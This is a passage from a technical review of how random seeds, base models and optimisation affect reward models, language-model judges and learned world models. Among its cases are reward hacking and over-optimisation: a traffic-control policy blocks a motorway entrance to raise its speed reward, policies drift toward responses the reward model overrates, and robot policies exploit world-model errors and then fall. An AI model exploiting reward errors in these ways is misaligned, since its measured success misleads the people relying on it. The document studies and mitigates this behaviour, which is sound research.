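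The short training of the final layers also makes the spread hard to interpret. Adam, the type of optimiser used here, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. The learning rate started at 0.00001 and fell gradually to zero over 2,060 steps, so a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. A typical starting weight is about 0.03 in size under the usual random draw. Many small moves in the same direction can still change the scores a good deal where fitting the training data requires it. Elsewhere, most of the random starting values must have remained, and longer training might have removed some of them.

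The shared network, by contrast, reduces the measured spread, because it excludes all variation from pretraining and from fine-tuning the layers below. The spread could therefore be larger or smaller than it would be between ten fully trained reward models. The experiment does show that starting 2,048 weights at different random values is enough to change the scores noticeably, even when the layers below them are identical.

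*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the ten reward models as a group were 95.6% accurate on ordinary chat, 81.8% on reasoning, 55.9% on safety and 44.5% on deliberately difficult chat, where guessing would give 50%. The network had evidently learned little from the preference data that could help it choose between responses on safety and difficult chat.

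### The base model is part of the initialisation

Choosing a base model for a reward model also means choosing its initialisation. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how this choice affects ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma.

They avoid having to choose which responses to test by using a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then look up the ranks of words that psychologists had already sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. The test covered 263 words and 54 versions of the prompt, half of which asked for the worst thing instead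 of the greatest.

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models differ in what they rate as good, not just in which words they favour. The effect size, Cohen's d, was between 0.40 and 0.43, so the two groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

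The effect was moderate, with a lot of overlap, but clearer at the top of the rankings, from which a policy is most likely to draw its answers. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 in Llama-based models.

The same difference exists in the language models before any preference training. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave them as answers, and found the same pattern both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the original pretrained ones. They also asked what reward would turn one language model into the other. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if π₁ is the starting policy and π₂ the best policy for a reward r, then

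r(x, y) = C(x) + β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

where C(x) is again an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Any two language models therefore define a reward, at least in principle. In practice, tokens that neither model would ever produce can have enormous ratios, so the researchers weighted each token's log ratio by its average probability under the two models. For the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom". The lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". They repeated the calculation for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with between one and 70 billion weights, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair.

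### How much preference data narrows the gap

The developers of the ten public reward models used different preference data and methods. To remove those differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. In one pair of runs, on about 77,000 preferences, the two models' rankings of agency and communion words differed most at the start. The gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The Llama-based model still ranked agency words higher, and the Gemma-based model still ranked communion words higher.

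Increasing the training data from 13,000 to 106,000 preferences reduced the gap, and about 100,000 seemed necessary to largely remove it. The source of the data made little difference. The 100,000 threshold may not hold for other base models, since reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both Llama-based and Gemma-based ones after that much data. There was also a large gap between two public reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 preferences. Their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

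Christian and colleagues' training method could also have helped preserve the differences. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Full fine-tuning can change the network more freely and might remove more of the base model's influence, though they did not test this. One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are probably also rare in preference data. If so, the data constrain their scores only indirectly, and those scores would be among the last to stop depending on the base model.

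### Changing the base model and changing the seed

Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, pretraining text, vocabulary and usually size, as well as in any instruction training their developers carried out. Comparing reward models built on them therefore gives little evidence about the effect of the pretraining seed, which changes only the initial weights, the order of the text and perhaps which part of one collection the model is trained on.

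Changing the seed scatters results unpredictably around an average. A preference that comes from the base model's training text or architecture shifts the average itself, so training ten more reward models on Llama would not remove a preference that all Llama models share. Christian and colleagues argue that the differences they found are systematic because they persist across model versions and sizes. Their controlled experiments used fixed seeds and were not repeated, so any single gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model could be partly due to chance. The consistency of the result across many models is better evidence than any one of those runs.

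Changing the base model usually affects accuracy much more than changing the seed. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data, choosing the learning rate separately for each. The best base model in each size range beat the Llama model of similar size by 3 to 14% on RewardBench. A reward model trained from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while one trained from a version already fine-tuned on example conversations scored 84.2. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the standard deviation between seeds was never more than 1.2 points.

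Average scores can hide differences between reward models built on different base models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on a harder benchmark that, in most categories, requires picking the one correct response out of four. Two of these models came from the same Skywork training pipeline but had different base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They were almost equal on mathematics (77.6% and 77.0%), but scored 66.3% and 50.0% on judging whether a response obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter.

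Biases can differ between reward models too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length by pairing an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one, written either concisely or at nearly three times the length. A reward model without a length bias would choose the correct solution equally often at either length. All five reward models they tested had a significant length bias. An older one, built on the DeBERTa language model, favoured long solutions, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred the incorrect solution to a long correct one. This reversal may not be due to the base model, because the newer models' developers also chose preference data to discourage length. Other biases did not depend on the base model. For example, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher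 when it was stated directly than when it came with an admission of uncertainty.

### Larger reward models and language-model judges

Seed studies of larger reward models appear to be very rare as of 2026. The largest models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with more than one seed had three billion weights, while many leading reward models have eight billion or more, and some have 70 billion. The falling agreement between fine-tuning seeds in that study is a reason to repeat the experiment at those larger sizes, but we can't predict the outcome from it.

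The same is true of language-model judges, which are general language models prompted to compare two responses, often in place of a trained reward model. Recent studies have measured a judge's consistency mostly by giving the same model the same prompt again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates this kind of instability from disagreement between different judge models. In its data, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials.

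A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same responses even when the developer tries to remove all randomness. In a pilot experiment, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare responses to 50 prompts, ten times each, with the sampling temperature set to zero so that it should always choose the most probable next word. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed about a third of the time, or 6.4% of the time across all 50. The overall winner was the same in every run.

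*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a higher rate: 21.2% of outcomes on individual prompts changed in an identical rerun. The study deliberately compared two models of nearly equal strength, so close comparisons were common. Rerunning the judge changed the overall result by 0.5 to 1.2 points, and using a different judge changed it by up to four points. The change from using a different judge reflects differences in architecture, data and training as well as any effect of the seed.

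A study of training seeds in judges would have to account for this retest noise. Suppose one judge chooses response A with probability p and a second judge chooses it with probability q. A judge disagrees with its own rerun with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), and the chance that the two judges disagree with each other is

disagreement between judges = average disagreement with own reruns + (p − q)²

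Only the last term comes from a difference between the judges. If two judges trained from different seeds disagreed on 10% of prompts, and each disagreed with its own reruns on 6.4%, the seeds would account for 3.6 percentage points of the disagreement. At the 21.2% rerun rate, two identical judges could disagree on about a fifth of prompts.

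## What happens when a policy is optimised against one reward model

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour responses that the reward model overrates, so they turn random errors, which average zero, into systematic ones.

### How selection favours overrated responses

A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. Let each response's score be

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve is 1.77 on average. The winner of best-of-16 therefore has an average score of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

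Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each contributes 1.25 on average to the winner's score, even though error averages zero across all responses. With a perfect reward model, the winner's quality would have averaged 1.77.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for other amounts of error. When both averages are zero,

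expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the reward model were less reliable, with errors that had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the winner's score would rise to 3.95 but its quality would fall to 0.79.

A reward model retrained from another seed makes different errors and often picks a different winner, but it still overrates that winner by 1.25 on average.

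A second reward model is more useful for checking the first one's choice. Let ρ be the correlation between the two models' errors. On average, the second model then gives the winner a score of

1.25 + 1.25ρ

If the two models' errors are independent, the second model gives the winner an average score of 1.25, which equals its average true quality. If the error correlation ρ is 1, the second score is 2.50, the same as the first, so the check can't detect the overestimate. This is why a reward model overrates outputs selected using another model with the same pretraining seed. On average, the second score is (1 + ρ)/2 times the first, so the 89% and 76% that Eisenstein and colleagues measured for shared and different pretraining seeds would correspond to error correlations of about 0.8 and 0.5. These estimates are rough because they assume that quality and error have equal variance.

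### More responses, or reinforcement learning

Drawing more responses slowly increases both the winner's quality and its error. For large n, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is close to √(2 ln n). The table continues the same example.

| Responses drawn | Winner's score | Due to quality | Due to error | Score from a second model with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
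| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.44 |

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the objective has

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

In the example, optimising with a KL penalty of strength β raises the average score by 2/β, half from quality and half from error. The KL distance from the starting policy is 1/β². The average response is overrated by 1 point at β = 1 and by 2 points at β = 0.5, which is more than the best-of-64 winner is overrated. A stronger penalty reduces the total error, but error still accounts for half of any gain in score.

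The KL distance for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 responses. The ideal policy at that distance would have an average score of 2.71, slightly above the 2.50 for best-of-16. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and without a KL penalty the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that add to the distance without affecting the score. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods. At equal reward-model scores they looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in quality.

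The KL penalty had little benefit in their experiments beyond stopping the policy earlier. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not change quality. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### When quality starts to fall

In the calculation above, more optimisation always improves quality, even though the score improves faster. Gao and colleagues point out that independent bell-curve errors can't make quality fall, so any fall must have another cause. They mainly suspect distribution shift. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so a reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

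A small change to the example makes quality fall. Suppose 1% of responses are of an unfamiliar kind, with a quality of −1, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 5. A set of 16 responses rarely includes an unfamiliar one, and the winner's average quality is still about 1.2. A set of 1,000 includes about ten, and one of them wins about three-quarters of the time, so the winner's average quality drops to about −0.1, slightly worse than that of a response picked at random.

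The seed matters more in this version of the example because networks trained from different seeds tend to differ most on unfamiliar inputs. The reward model's initial weights can therefore affect which unfamiliar response scores highest, and policies trained against reward models from different seeds may learn different undesirable behaviours.

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation systematically. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion weights in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

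As optimisation went on, the large model's scores rose and then fell, while the small model's kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the improvement in the large model's score closely followed

best-of-n: improvement = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: improvement = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the improvement peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

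"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between the initial rates at which the two reward models' scores rise to selection for the learned model's errors. It attributes the later decline in quality, which b controls, mostly to distribution shift. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality began to decline later. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with six billion weights improved less than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same KL distance.

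### What later work has added

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these policies get worse if training takes them too far from their starting point. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answers to those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

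Gao and colleagues had not found a simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

In a model where response quality follows a bell curve and is independent from one response to the next, a comparison gives information only about the two responses in it, so M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. No method can do better than picking the best of these, whose expected quality grows as the square root of log M. Moving the policy further than the data can support adds no quality and risks over-optimisation, so the KL limit should grow in proportion to log M.

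They tested this by using a 70-billion-weight reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the number of responses, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest quality. With the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, and log M explained 99.0%. The data therefore show that returns diminish sharply, but for that model they don't establish the exact formula. The square root's better fit was clearer for the two larger models when the labels had no noise.

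These studies relate over-optimisation to the size of the reward model and the amount of data. They report little about how much the peak moves when only the reward model's seed changes. A developer with a single reward model would need to know this before deciding when to stop optimising.

### Training a new policy on an old reward

A reward model can appear to work because one policy does well with it, and then fail with another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this a relearning failure. They studied a common procedure in which the policy and the reward model train together. The policy acts, a judge compares short stretches of its behaviour, the reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Researchers usually report how well the policy trained this way does.

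In a further test, McKinney and colleagues froze the finished reward model, trained a new policy on it from random initial weights, and scored both policies with the true reward. They knew the true reward because they had used it to simulate the judge.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards with little effort. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, but kept the total at 2,000 comparisons. At each setting they ran reward learning ten times, then trained five new policies on each frozen reward.

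Training the first policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse. The researchers suggest that this happened because the reward model learned from different comparisons. When the first policy had eight million steps of training in total, it soon ran well, and nearly all the comparisons were between stretches of good running. With one million steps, the comparisons covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. A new policy starts by moving at random, so it needs a reward that can distinguish terrible movement from slightly less terrible movement. A reward model trained mostly on good running had little data from which to learn this distinction.

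A smaller experiment shows how the outcome can vary from run to run. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favours staying in the inside room. The first policy usually stayed there, so the reward model had few comparisons from the outside room to constrain its scores there. In some runs, the model scored parts of the outside room higher than anywhere inside.

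Over 20 seeds, some new policies did much better than the first policy, and almost as many did much worse, with those getting a true reward close to zero. The differences must come from the reward-learning runs, because in the grid experiments McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward directly instead of training one. Using the average of five reward networks removed the failures in this environment.

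However, the reward-learning runs differed in more than the reward model's initial weights. The first policy also explored at random, so each run had different behaviour to compare and therefore different training data. The experiment shows that runs can differ greatly in a region the training data covers poorly, but not how much of the difference comes from initialisation alone.

The effect of longer training also depends on the task. McKinney and colleagues repeated that part of the study in a simpler 10-by-10 grid, where the policy only had to reach one corner. Beyond 400,000 steps, the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one increased, but the new policies did no worse.

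### A case where new policies mostly succeeded

Later evidence is more encouraging for rewards that start from a human-written formula. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) started with formulas that led to unintended behaviour when policies were optimised against them. In a traffic simulation, for example, the formula rewarded the average speed of all vehicles, and the policy learned to block a motorway entrance so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. The method trained a network to add corrections to the formula, using a judge's comparisons between the current policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy. Extra terms in the loss discouraged corrections where the formula already matched the judge's preferences.

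Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran McKinney and colleagues' test, training new policies from new seeds on the repaired rewards. In all three environments (traffic control, pandemic lockdown rules and insulin dosing for diabetes), the new policies were close to optimal after the usual amount of training. Training for much longer gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as they used while repairing the reward.

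The human-written formula may partly explain this success. It still provides a reward in situations that no comparison covers, where a reward learned from scratch depends much more on its initial weights. The comparisons with a reference policy may also have improved coverage. But the results come from three seeds per environment, too few to rule out occasional failures.

### Reward seeds and policy seeds

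Even two policies trained on the same reward can differ, because policy training has its own randomness, including which responses the policy samples.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, measured this using fixed formulas as rewards, so none of the variation came from training a reward model. They trained an eight-billion-weight language model to decide, at each point in a group conversation, whether to speak or stay silent. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They trained three policies with each reward, each with a different seed.

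To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, they cut it off halfway and counted how often the decision changed. They then did the same after replacing the reasoning with neutral filler text. The table gives the second rate minus the first, so a positive number means that half of the real reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
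|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Bonus for using the reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The averages differ by 0.056, but the policies trained only for correct decisions have a standard deviation of 0.091. The effect changes sign between seeds, so a researcher who trained one policy per reward could have concluded either that the bonus reduced the use of reasoning or that it greatly increased it.

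Testing each policy on more conversations would not have solved this, because each of the six results, including the negative one, was already statistically significant on its own. If the spread in these few runs is typical, reliably detecting a difference of 0.056 would take about 30 policies per reward.

Other effects of the reward are large enough to see despite variation between random seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs. The strictest reward required a program to pass every test, while looser ones ignored tests with long inputs, so a slow program could still earn full reward. On hard problems, policies trained with looser rewards wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while those trained with stricter rewards wrote more that gave wrong answers. This trade-off persisted across seeds for models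 with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Both studies changed the reward on purpose. Two reward models that differ only in their seed may differ much less, so policy noise could easily hide the effect of the reward seed or be mistaken for it. Separating the two effects requires training several policies on each reward model, as in the HalfCheetah experiment.

### Accuracy and the speed of policy training

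Reward models trained from different seeds usually have similar accuracy, but equally accurate reward models can train policies at very different speeds. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the difference in speed to reward variance, which is the variance of one reward model's scores across the responses a given policy is likely to write for a prompt.

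The usual reinforcement learning methods make a response more likely if it scores better than the policy's other responses. If all the likely responses have almost the same score, there is little to push the policy in any direction, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

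(reward variance)^(−1/3)

An eightfold drop in reward variance therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to both the score the policy trains on and true quality.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion weights against each of several reward models, using a high-quality public reward model as the standard of true quality. They normalised all the scores to a common scale. Five of the reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly and had reward variances of 0.31 to 0.63. They made another by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11.

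True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the less accurate models gave better results than training on the true scores. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of reward variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

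Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. With an imperfect reward model, true quality stopped improving sooner and could fall. Errors also add to reward variance. In the earlier example, they account for half of the variance in scores. One inaccurate public reward model in the study had the highest reward variance for every policy tested. Its scores rose the most during training, but true quality did not. For best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, since only the order of the scores matters.

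Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another. In a comparison of public reward models, the one that improved true quality the most varied by policy.

Reward variance measures how much one reward model's scores vary across responses, not how much models trained from different seeds disagree. Suppose one seed's model scores three responses 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and another's scores them 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. Both models have low reward variance, but they rank the responses in opposite orders. If both instead scored the responses 0, 2 and 4, reward variance would be high and the models would agree completely.

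## How world models from different seeds diverge in rollouts and planning

A reward model scores a finished response once, but a planner feeds a world model's predictions back into the model, often a hundred times. Two world models whose single-step predictions differ only slightly can therefore predict very different states by the end of a rollout.

### How one-step differences grow

Take two world models, f and g, trained from different seeds. Start both from the same state, give them the same actions, and let d_h be the distance between their predicted states after h steps. Two numbers limit how fast this distance can grow:

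- e is the largest distance between the two models' predictions from the same state and action.
- L is the most that one step of f can stretch the distance between two states. If two states are 1 apart, f's predictions from them are at most L apart.

At the next step, f would put its own state and g's state at most L × d_h apart. From g's state, the two models' predictions differ by at most e more. So

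d_(h+1) ≤ L d_h + e

The distance starts at zero, so it is at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. Adding up the series gives

d_h ≤ e (L^h − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is 1, the formula becomes 0/0, and the bound is its limit, e × h, because each step adds at most e. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a bound of this kind for the gap between a learned model and the real environment, and the same argument works for two learned models. The table gives the bound for e = 0.01.

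| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 26 |

With L = 1.05, more than 90% of the possible gap appears in the second half of the rollout, so a 50-step test would miss most of it.

Real gaps are often much smaller than the bound, because few steps stretch a difference by the maximum amount, errors in different directions can cancel, and a robot's joints have a limited range of motion. But the bound is guaranteed only if e covers every state the rollouts reach. A value of e measured on test data can be too small, since networks from different seeds tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs.

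An L below 1 keeps the two models' predictions close together but doesn't make them accurate. Suppose the real system stays at position 1, while both models predict that each step multiplies the position by about 0.9. After 100 steps both predictions are near zero, so the models agree almost perfectly but are both wrong by nearly 1.

Some divergence between rollouts comes from the physical system being modelled. *GPUSimBench* (2026) reports that rollouts from hand-written physics simulators diverge when objects make many contacts, even with fixed seeds and deliberate randomness turned off. Collisions amplify the small rounding differences in a graphics processor's arithmetic. Rollouts from two nearly perfect world models of such a system would also diverge.

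### Growth measured in trained models

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this stretching in copies of the Robotic World Model, a published world model for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The model predicts 45 numbers, such as body speed and joint angles, 50 times per simulated second. Singh started two copies of the same trained network from almost identical internal states, gave them the same commands, and recorded how fast the gap between them grew.

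Whether small differences grew or shrank depended on how far ahead the network had predicted during training. In networks trained to predict a single step, they grew at an average rate of 0.61 per second. They shrank at an average of 0.43 per second in networks trained on their own 8-step rollouts, and 1.38 per second in those trained on 32-step rollouts. A rate of r per second, negative when differences shrink, corresponds to L = exp(r/50) per step, which gives 1.012, 0.991 and 0.973. With these values, e = 0.01 and 100 steps, the formula gives gaps of about 1.9, 0.7 and 0.3.

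A one-step test favours the networks that do worse in long rollouts. The networks trained one step ahead had 14% less error than the 8-step networks at the first step, but 2.6 times as much after 100 steps and 5.4 times as much after 368. During one-step training, a network only receives true states as input, so it never learns to correct its own mistakes.

Accuracy depends on the size of each new error as well as on the stretching rate. The version of the Robotic World Model that its developers released amplifies small differences at 0.70 per second, but its errors are low. Its developers trained it on about 750 times as much data as Singh had. In contrast, of 17 networks that were less accurate after 100 steps than assuming no change, 15 did not amplify small differences.

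In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained world models for the same robot on about 5.4 million transitions, with three seeds per method. One of their methods cuts a training rollout short when several prediction heads in the network disagree too much. The table gives the average error, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

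| Training method | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts of 8 steps | 0.274 (0.002) | 0.458 (0.006) |
| Rollouts of 32 steps | 0.314 (0.001) | 0.429 (0.021) |
| Rollouts cut short by disagreement | 0.288 (0.002) | 0.389 (0.007) |

For the networks trained on 32-step rollouts, the average error rose by 37% on the longer forecasts, while the spread between seeds rose about twentyfold. For the other two training methods, the spread roughly tripled. Estimates of spread from three seeds are very imprecise, so the difference between the methods may be due to chance.

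The choice of seed can matter less when networks model physical systems. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, trained two types of network to predict four simulated systems, including a turbulent fluid and a chemical reaction that forms spots and spirals. They retrained every network on the same data with a second seed. One-step errors changed by about an eighth at most, and usually by much less. The overall pattern also held over 100-step rollouts, although the second seed visibly changed the error of one network type on the chemical reaction and of the other on a simple flow. For a quantum fluid, the new seed reversed which type had the lower one-step error, but it didn't change the study's main conclusion about which type gives more reliable uncertainty estimates.

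A test with only two seeds can easily miss an occasional bad run. This test was also fairly easy, because the starting states came from the same simulator settings as the training data and no planner chose the inputs.

### How planners and policies exploit a model's errors

A planner favours action sequences that its world model overrates, just as best-of-n favours responses that a reward model overrates. But the planner can search far more options. With five possible actions per step, there are nearly ten million sequences of ten actions. An early action can lead to a state where the world model predicts a better outcome than would really occur, and every later prediction then builds on that mistake. A world model trained from another seed may make mistakes in different states, so the planner would choose a different sequence.

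Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express the problem as

real return ≥ predicted return − C

where the return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, and C is the largest possible overestimate. C depends on the worst prediction error in the region where the policy uses the model. It also grows quickly with the length of the rollout, because an error at one step affects the rewards at all later steps. If each step adds one unit of error and later rewards count fully, ten steps give 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, and a hundred steps give 5,050. A low average error on test data does not limit C, because the policy may go where the test data do not.

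In an audit, Singh trained policies inside three rebuilt copies of the Robotic World Model and then ran them in a separate physics simulation. These policies had higher predicted returns (3.8 to 5.1) than a policy trained in the released model (2.1). In the physics simulation, they fell over in every episode, while the policy from the released model fell in 10% of episodes.

The rebuilt copies had learned from about 160 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell. At most 0.2% of their predicted episodes ended in a fall. The policies had also reached states and commands that were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy that walks well. Retraining the world model from another seed would probably not have solved this, because the new model would have learned from the same recordings, which contained no falls.

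### Why better prediction can give worse control

In a larger experiment, Singh fine-tuned the released model on data from the physics simulation and saved 18 copies after different amounts of training. All 18 predicted the physics better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 fine-tuning steps were enough to cause this.

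Only two of the 18 copies improved on the original at 100 steps, so longer forecasts gave some warning, but 100-step error did not reliably rank the copies by how well their policies walked. Taking a policy already known to walk and running it inside each copy gave a much better ranking, with a correlation of 0.84. This test requires a trusted policy, which a developer building a first world model may not have. It may also measure little more than how far fine-tuning moved each copy from the model that the trusted policy came from.

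*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a simulator had a higher average error but was more accurate in the regions to which control is most sensitive. The method trains a world model to be most accurate in those regions. For a pendulum, its average error was about 1.4 times that of an ordinary world model, but its error in the sensitive regions was less than half as large. Policies trained in the new simulators came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks, including the pendulum, while policies trained in the ordinary simulators failed on three of the four. The two methods also collected their data differently, which may account for part of the gap.

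Average error counts every test state equally, but success at a task can depend on a few of them. When a pendulum is almost upright, a tiny error can change which way the model predicts it will fall. Models from two seeds could therefore have the same average error and still differ in whether a policy trained on them can balance the pendulum.

### Four standard methods

Researchers have developed several ways to keep a planner or policy from exploiting a single model. Most involve training an ensemble of networks with different starting weights, often each on a different random resample of the data.

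PETS, a planning method from 2018, picks a network at random for each prediction. Each network outputs a bell curve for the next state, with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

next state ~ N(μ_i(s, a), σ_i²(s, a)), with i drawn at random from the E networks

The planner runs many such rollouts for each sequence of actions and averages their rewards. If one of five networks overestimates a plan's reward by ten points and the others are accurate, the average is only about two points too high.

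Drawing a new network at every step can hide how far rollouts from the individual networks would diverge. Suppose L is 1 and each network makes the same error at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across networks. After 100 steps, the standard deviation between rollouts is 1 if each rollout follows a single network, but only about 0.1 if the network is redrawn at random at every step, because the errors partly cancel. A variant of PETS avoids this by keeping the same network for a whole rollout.

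Random switching also treats disagreement between networks as if it were chance in the environment. Frauenknecht and colleagues show that, on a simple random walk, this makes rollouts spread much more widely than the real system.

MBPO, from 2019, trains a policy on many short rollouts. Each starts from a state that the real system has visited and lasts only k steps:

s₀ from real data, then s_(t+1) predicted from s_t and a_t, for t = 0 to k − 1

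With e = 0.01 and L = 1.05, the gap between two models is at most 0.055 after five steps and at most 26 after a hundred. But short rollouts can lead to short-sighted decisions, as Frauenknecht and colleagues point out.

MOPO, from 2020, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the ensemble is uncertain:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The uncertainty estimate is u, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 2, an action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3 has a penalised reward of 4, while one with a predicted reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has a penalised reward of 6. The policy therefore learns to choose the second. A large enough predicted reward can still outweigh the penalty.

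MOReL, also from 2020, does not allow that trade. It measures the largest disagreement between any two networks,

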